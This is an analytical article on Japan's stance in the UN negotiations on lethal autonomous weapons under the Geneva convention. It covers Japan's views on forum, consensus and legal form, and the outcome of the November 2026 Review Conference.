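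He also suggested the informal consultations that the Assembly later arranged.

States missed Guterres's target. He appealed again for a binding instrument in a video message to the Review Conference in November 2026, according to *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026). The conference instead gave negotiators until 2028 to work on a possible accord, the Associated Press reported.

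## Why does Japan oppose moving the negotiations out of the Geneva convention?

Japan thinks rules on autonomous weapons will work only if the states with the most advanced technology accept them. Those states take part in the CCW, and Japan doubts that they would join a separate process. This is a reasonable argument for negotiating in Geneva, but a weaker one for letting any one state block a decision, and it does not show that non-binding rules would be enough.

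### Forum, consensus and legal form

In its 2024 working paper, Japan took separate positions on forum, procedure and legal form. It said it "strongly supports the continuation of the discussions under the CCW" and called "the development of rules by consensus" key to making the rules effective. It also said the outcome required "not legal bindingness, but rather effective rules", and suggested codes of conduct, guidelines, good practices and political declarations.

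A government can accept any of these claims and reject the others. If the CCW's parties adopted a binding protocol on autonomous weapons by consensus, as they did for blinding lasers, Japan would get the forum and procedure it wants. It would get neither if the General Assembly adopted a non-binding political declaration by majority vote.

Many supporters of a treaty agreed with Japan about the forum. In October 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiating a protocol inside the CCW (Løvold 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). They disagreed with Japan about legal form and wanted a result within a year.

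Read strictly, Japan's position on legal form does not rule out a treaty, because Japan said only that the outcome does not need to be binding. But all the examples it gave are non-binding, so its preference for a non-binding outcome is clear enough.

### Why Japan wants the major powers to take part

Japan argues that the talks should stay in the CCW because rules on LAWS must be universal to be effective, which requires the states with advanced technology to take part.

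If sixty countries signed a strict treaty without China, Russia and the United States, they would give up weapons that their rivals could keep, and the largest weapons programmes would be unaffected. Japan has more reason than most to worry about this. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), an article on a Japanese news site, reports that North Korea and Russia voted against that autumn's draft resolution on LAWS in the First Committee, while China abstained. If Japan joined a treaty without them, it would be bound by the rules while its neighbours' weapons remained unregulated. Japan's own paper mentions only a "challenging security environment".

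The argument is weakest in assuming that states that take part in the talks will accept the rules they produce. The major powers have attended the Geneva talks for years without accepting any new binding rule. Even when a protocol passes by consensus, some parties don't join it. According to 日本時事新聞, only 111 of the convention's 128 parties had joined the protocol on blinding lasers by May 2026. Consensus means only that no party objected when the text was adopted, but it still has some value, because a government that let a text through will find it harder to dismiss later.

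Universality alone does not justify non-binding rules, and Japan does not state the other premise its argument needs. The obvious one is that the major powers will accept a code of conduct more readily than a treaty. The United States gave this some support in a working paper of 4 November 2026, where it called a non-binding instrument the best option, arguing that governments could update it as technology changed and apply it at once without waiting for ratification. But governments may also accept a code more readily because ignoring it has fewer consequences, in which case wide acceptance would be little evidence that the rules work.

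Consensus also gives Japan a veto. Japan does not list this as a benefit, but it could use the veto to block rules that don't strike the balance it wants between "humanitarian considerations and security perspectives."

### How Japan's wording changed

Japan was more open about legal form two months before it wrote the working paper. That March, its deputy representative to the Conference on Disarmament, Shigeru Umetsu, told the GGE that if states worked steadily on the substance, "we will naturally see what the form of the outcome should be" (Delegation of Japan to the Conference on Disarmament, *General statement*, 2024). He also hoped that discussions outside the CCW would "further enrich the GGE", which should remain the central framework, a position consistent with Japan's votes in New York.

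The May paper was blunter about legal form. In August, Japan's delegation to the Conference on Disarmament repeated the universality argument to the GGE almost word for word but left out the line on binding legal force.

That October, Japan's disarmament ambassador, Tomiko Ichikawa (2024), told the First Committee that the participation of states with high technological capabilities was "crucial", but acknowledged the complaint that the CCW leaves countries out by adding that it was "also important to ensure inclusivity". A year later, Ichikawa (2025) said only that the GGE "remains the most appropriate venue".

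In November 2025 the CCW's parties held a 31-minute annual meeting and skipped the general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will. In a working paper for the meeting, Japan (2025) called for "effective rules under the CCW" to strengthen IHL and ensure that all states implement it. Japan did not say whether the rules should be binding, and it no longer singled out states with advanced technology. The paper is less than two pages long and also covers mines, explosive weapons in towns and the convention's finances, so the omissions may just reflect its length.

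Ichikawa raised the major powers' participation again on 7 September 2026, at a meeting to prepare the Review Conference. The Delegation of Japan to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) wanted the talks to stay in the CCW "with its 128 High Contracting Parties including major players" and to work towards "rules that can command consensus", but again did not mention legal form.

Japan has therefore kept repeating its claims about forum and consensus, but it does not repeat its claim about legal form in any of these later statements. It may have softened its position on form, or it may have seen no point in arguing about it while the GGE's mandate left the question open. The second explanation seems more likely, because Japan had already said in March 2024 that the group should settle the substance first.

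### The joint statement of May 2025

Japan went further in New York on 12 May 2025, at consultations that the Assembly had ordered the year before. It joined 20 other states in a statement that said a process outside the GGE "would take us backwards rather than forwards". An Australian diplomat delivered the statement, which appears in *Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Permanent Mission of Australia to the United Nations, 2025).

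By May 2025, Japan was openly opposing a parallel process. It had not joined the United States and Australia when they rejected one in 2023, and its 2024 paper supported the CCW without criticizing any alternative.

The group also cited the GGE's expertise, a reason that Japan's paper does not give. Autonomous weapons raise "very complex issues", and the GGE brings together military, technical and legal specialists who have worked on them for years. A new forum would presumably have to repeat much of that work. This is a fair point about cost and delay, though the same specialists could take part in a new forum.

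The 21 states replied to countries outside the CCW that the GGE is open to observers and that any country may join the convention. They welcomed Singapore and Trinidad and Tobago as the convention's newest members. They also described the consultations as a chance to inform the wider UN membership about the GGE's work, a much smaller role than treaty supporters had in mind.

The list of signatories illustrates how separate the claims are. It includes Luxembourg, which wants a binding CCW protocol, and Australia, which said in 2023 that it was too early to negotiate one. Of Japan's six partners on the draft articles, all but the United States signed. The statement does not address legal form, and if it had, Luxembourg and Australia probably could not both have signed it.

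### Objections to the consensus rule

Human Rights Watch says a few military powers, "notably India, Israel, Russia, and the United States", have repeatedly used the consensus rule to block proposals for treaty negotiations. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) calls for a forum that is "accessible to all and blockable by none".

Japan argues that a rule adopted over these states' objections would not restrain them, which is probably true of Russia. But requiring their agreement lets the states with the most to lose decide how strict the rules are, and they have no reason to hurry. The CCW's parties adopted their most recent protocol, on explosive remnants of war, in 2003, as Løvold (2026) notes in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

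Majority voting would not remove the influence of powerful states either. When Stop Killer Robots made its demand, it also complained that "a small number of highly-militarised states" had weakened the 2024 resolution in the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The sponsors could have passed a stronger text with fewer votes, an option they would not have had in Geneva, but they chose not to.

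Another complaint is that countries outside the CCW have no say in its decisions. The joint statement replies that they are free to join. This is true, but if a small state joined, any other member could still block what it wanted.

Human Rights Watch adds that the Geneva talks have neglected ethics, human rights law, proliferation and the risk of an arms race. Neither Japan's paper nor the joint statement contains much of a response to this criticism. Japan seems content for the talks to concentrate on the law of armed conflict, as a forum built around that law naturally will.

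### The treaties Japan joined anyway

States can also make a treaty without the major powers and hope that it changes how non-members behave. Armies may stop buying a weapon that their allies have banned, and manufacturers may lose customers. Governments made such treaties on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, both outside the CCW. China, Russia and the United States have joined neither treaty.

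Japan has joined both the mine ban treaty and the cluster munitions convention. In one 2024 speech, Ambassador Ichikawa both called the participation of high-technology states crucial and described Japan as a "staunch supporter" of the two conventions. Japan held the presidency of the mine ban treaty's meeting of parties in 2025, and spent more than $73 million on clearing mines and cluster munitions in fiscal year 2024. It evidently believes that a treaty can be useful even when major powers stay out.

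The Arms Trade Treaty complicates the argument for the consensus rule. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on its text in 2013, and supporters took it to the General Assembly, which adopted it by vote. Japan had helped promote the treaty from the start, and Ichikawa called it "a powerful and meaningful instrument".

Japan could reply that autonomous weapons are different from mines. Mines are cheap and simple, and many of the armies that laid them were small, so a treaty without the largest powers could still prevent a great deal of harm. If a few countries lead in military AI, a treaty without them would prevent a smaller share of the harm. This is a decent argument, though it gets weaker as the technology spreads.

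Recent events also give Japan's side some support, because they suggest that a ban can be hard to keep when a dangerous neighbour has not accepted it. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland decided in 2025 to leave the mine ban treaty because they felt threatened by Russia, which had never been bound by it. All five had signed the joint statement that May.

Japan insists on the major powers' involvement for some weapons, such as nuclear weapons, but not for others. On 24 November 2026 its foreign minister, Toshimitsu Motegi, announced that Japan would not even observe the review conference of the nuclear ban treaty, and stressed that nuclear-armed countries had to be involved, according to News On Japan's *Japan Declines to Attend Nuclear Disarmament Conference as Observer*. One plausible reason for the difference is how much Japan's defence depends on the weapon. Japan relies on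 American nuclear weapons for protection and hopes that autonomous systems will save manpower, but it decided that it could manage without mines and cluster munitions.

Consensus can also prevent a weaker rule from undermining a stronger one. In 2011 the CCW's parties considered a protocol on cluster munitions that would have restricted the weapons less than the 2008 treaty. According to the United Nations record, the American delegate acknowledged that many states were concerned about the draft. The parties did not adopt it. The consensus requirement, which supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty now criticize, benefited states that wanted to preserve the stricter ban.

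### The Review Conference of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, was a good test of the consensus rule because most of the states there wanted more than it agreed to. By September, Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) had counted 76 states in favour of negotiating on the basis of the GGE's text, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties. On 29 October, 163 states voted in the First Committee to call on the CCW to "advance to negotiations". Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against.

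The conference had several proposals in front of it, which differed on the product as well as the deadline:

| Proposal or decision | Product | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria and six other states | A new protocol | 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee on the subject | A new protocol | 2028 | 15 days a year |
| United States | A non-binding instrument | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
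| Mandate adopted | An instrument of undecided legal force | 2028 | 10 days a year |

Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports that a dispute over the rights of observers disrupted the meeting from the first morning. The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text became weaker on the last night. On Friday afternoon delegates were discussing a "framework protocol". This became a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning the draft asked states to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the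 reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

Løvold, who works for Lex International, which favours a treaty, holds the United States responsible as well as Russia. The Guardian also attributed the collapse to Russian objections, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). The conference's final document names no state as having objected.

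日本時事新聞 gives the fullest account of that document. The GGE must draw up an instrument by consensus, "without prejudging its nature", that sets out how IHL applies to LAWS and how states should implement it. The group will also consider whether the law needs further development. Its report, due in 2028, must recommend a legal form, including whether the parties should adopt the text as a binding protocol. This is some progress on the 2023 mandate, which covered only the elements of an instrument. The first session will begin on 1 March 2027.

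The result has advantages for Japan, since every major power is still in the talks. The conference also endorsed the elements that the GGE had agreed in September, which resemble what Japan asked for in 2024: a responsible chain of human command, limits on how the weapon operates, a way to deactivate it where feasible, and precautions against bias. Russia and the United States did not block any of this, an outcome that a treaty conference without them could not have obtained.

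Agreement required major concessions, though. The International Committee of the Red Cross complained that the GGE had failed to agree on the substance of any prohibitions or restrictions and had mostly confirmed general principles of existing law. A ban on weapons whose behaviour users cannot predict had broad support but was left out of the final text. Japan had argued that universality would make the rules effective, but if the major powers accept them mainly because they add no new obligations, Japan has universality without much effectiveness.

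The critics were right that very few states could block what most others wanted, but their alternative remains untested. Løvold concludes that states serious about the problem will now have to go elsewhere. A treaty made elsewhere could contain the prohibitions that Russia removed, though Russia would almost certainly not join it. Its value would depend on how much it changed the conduct of the states that did join and of the companies that sell to them. Japan has not addressed that question for autonomous weapons, but its support for the mine ban suggests that it thinks such a treaty can have a considerable effect.

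Japan attended the conference, but 日本時事新聞 could not confirm from the published documents what Japan said there. 日本時事新聞 considers Japan's preference for a forum with the major powers reasonable, and asks the government to say before the March session whether it still holds its 2024 view. The GGE can recommend a binding protocol in 2028 only if nobody objects, so Japan will have to decide by then whether it could accept one.
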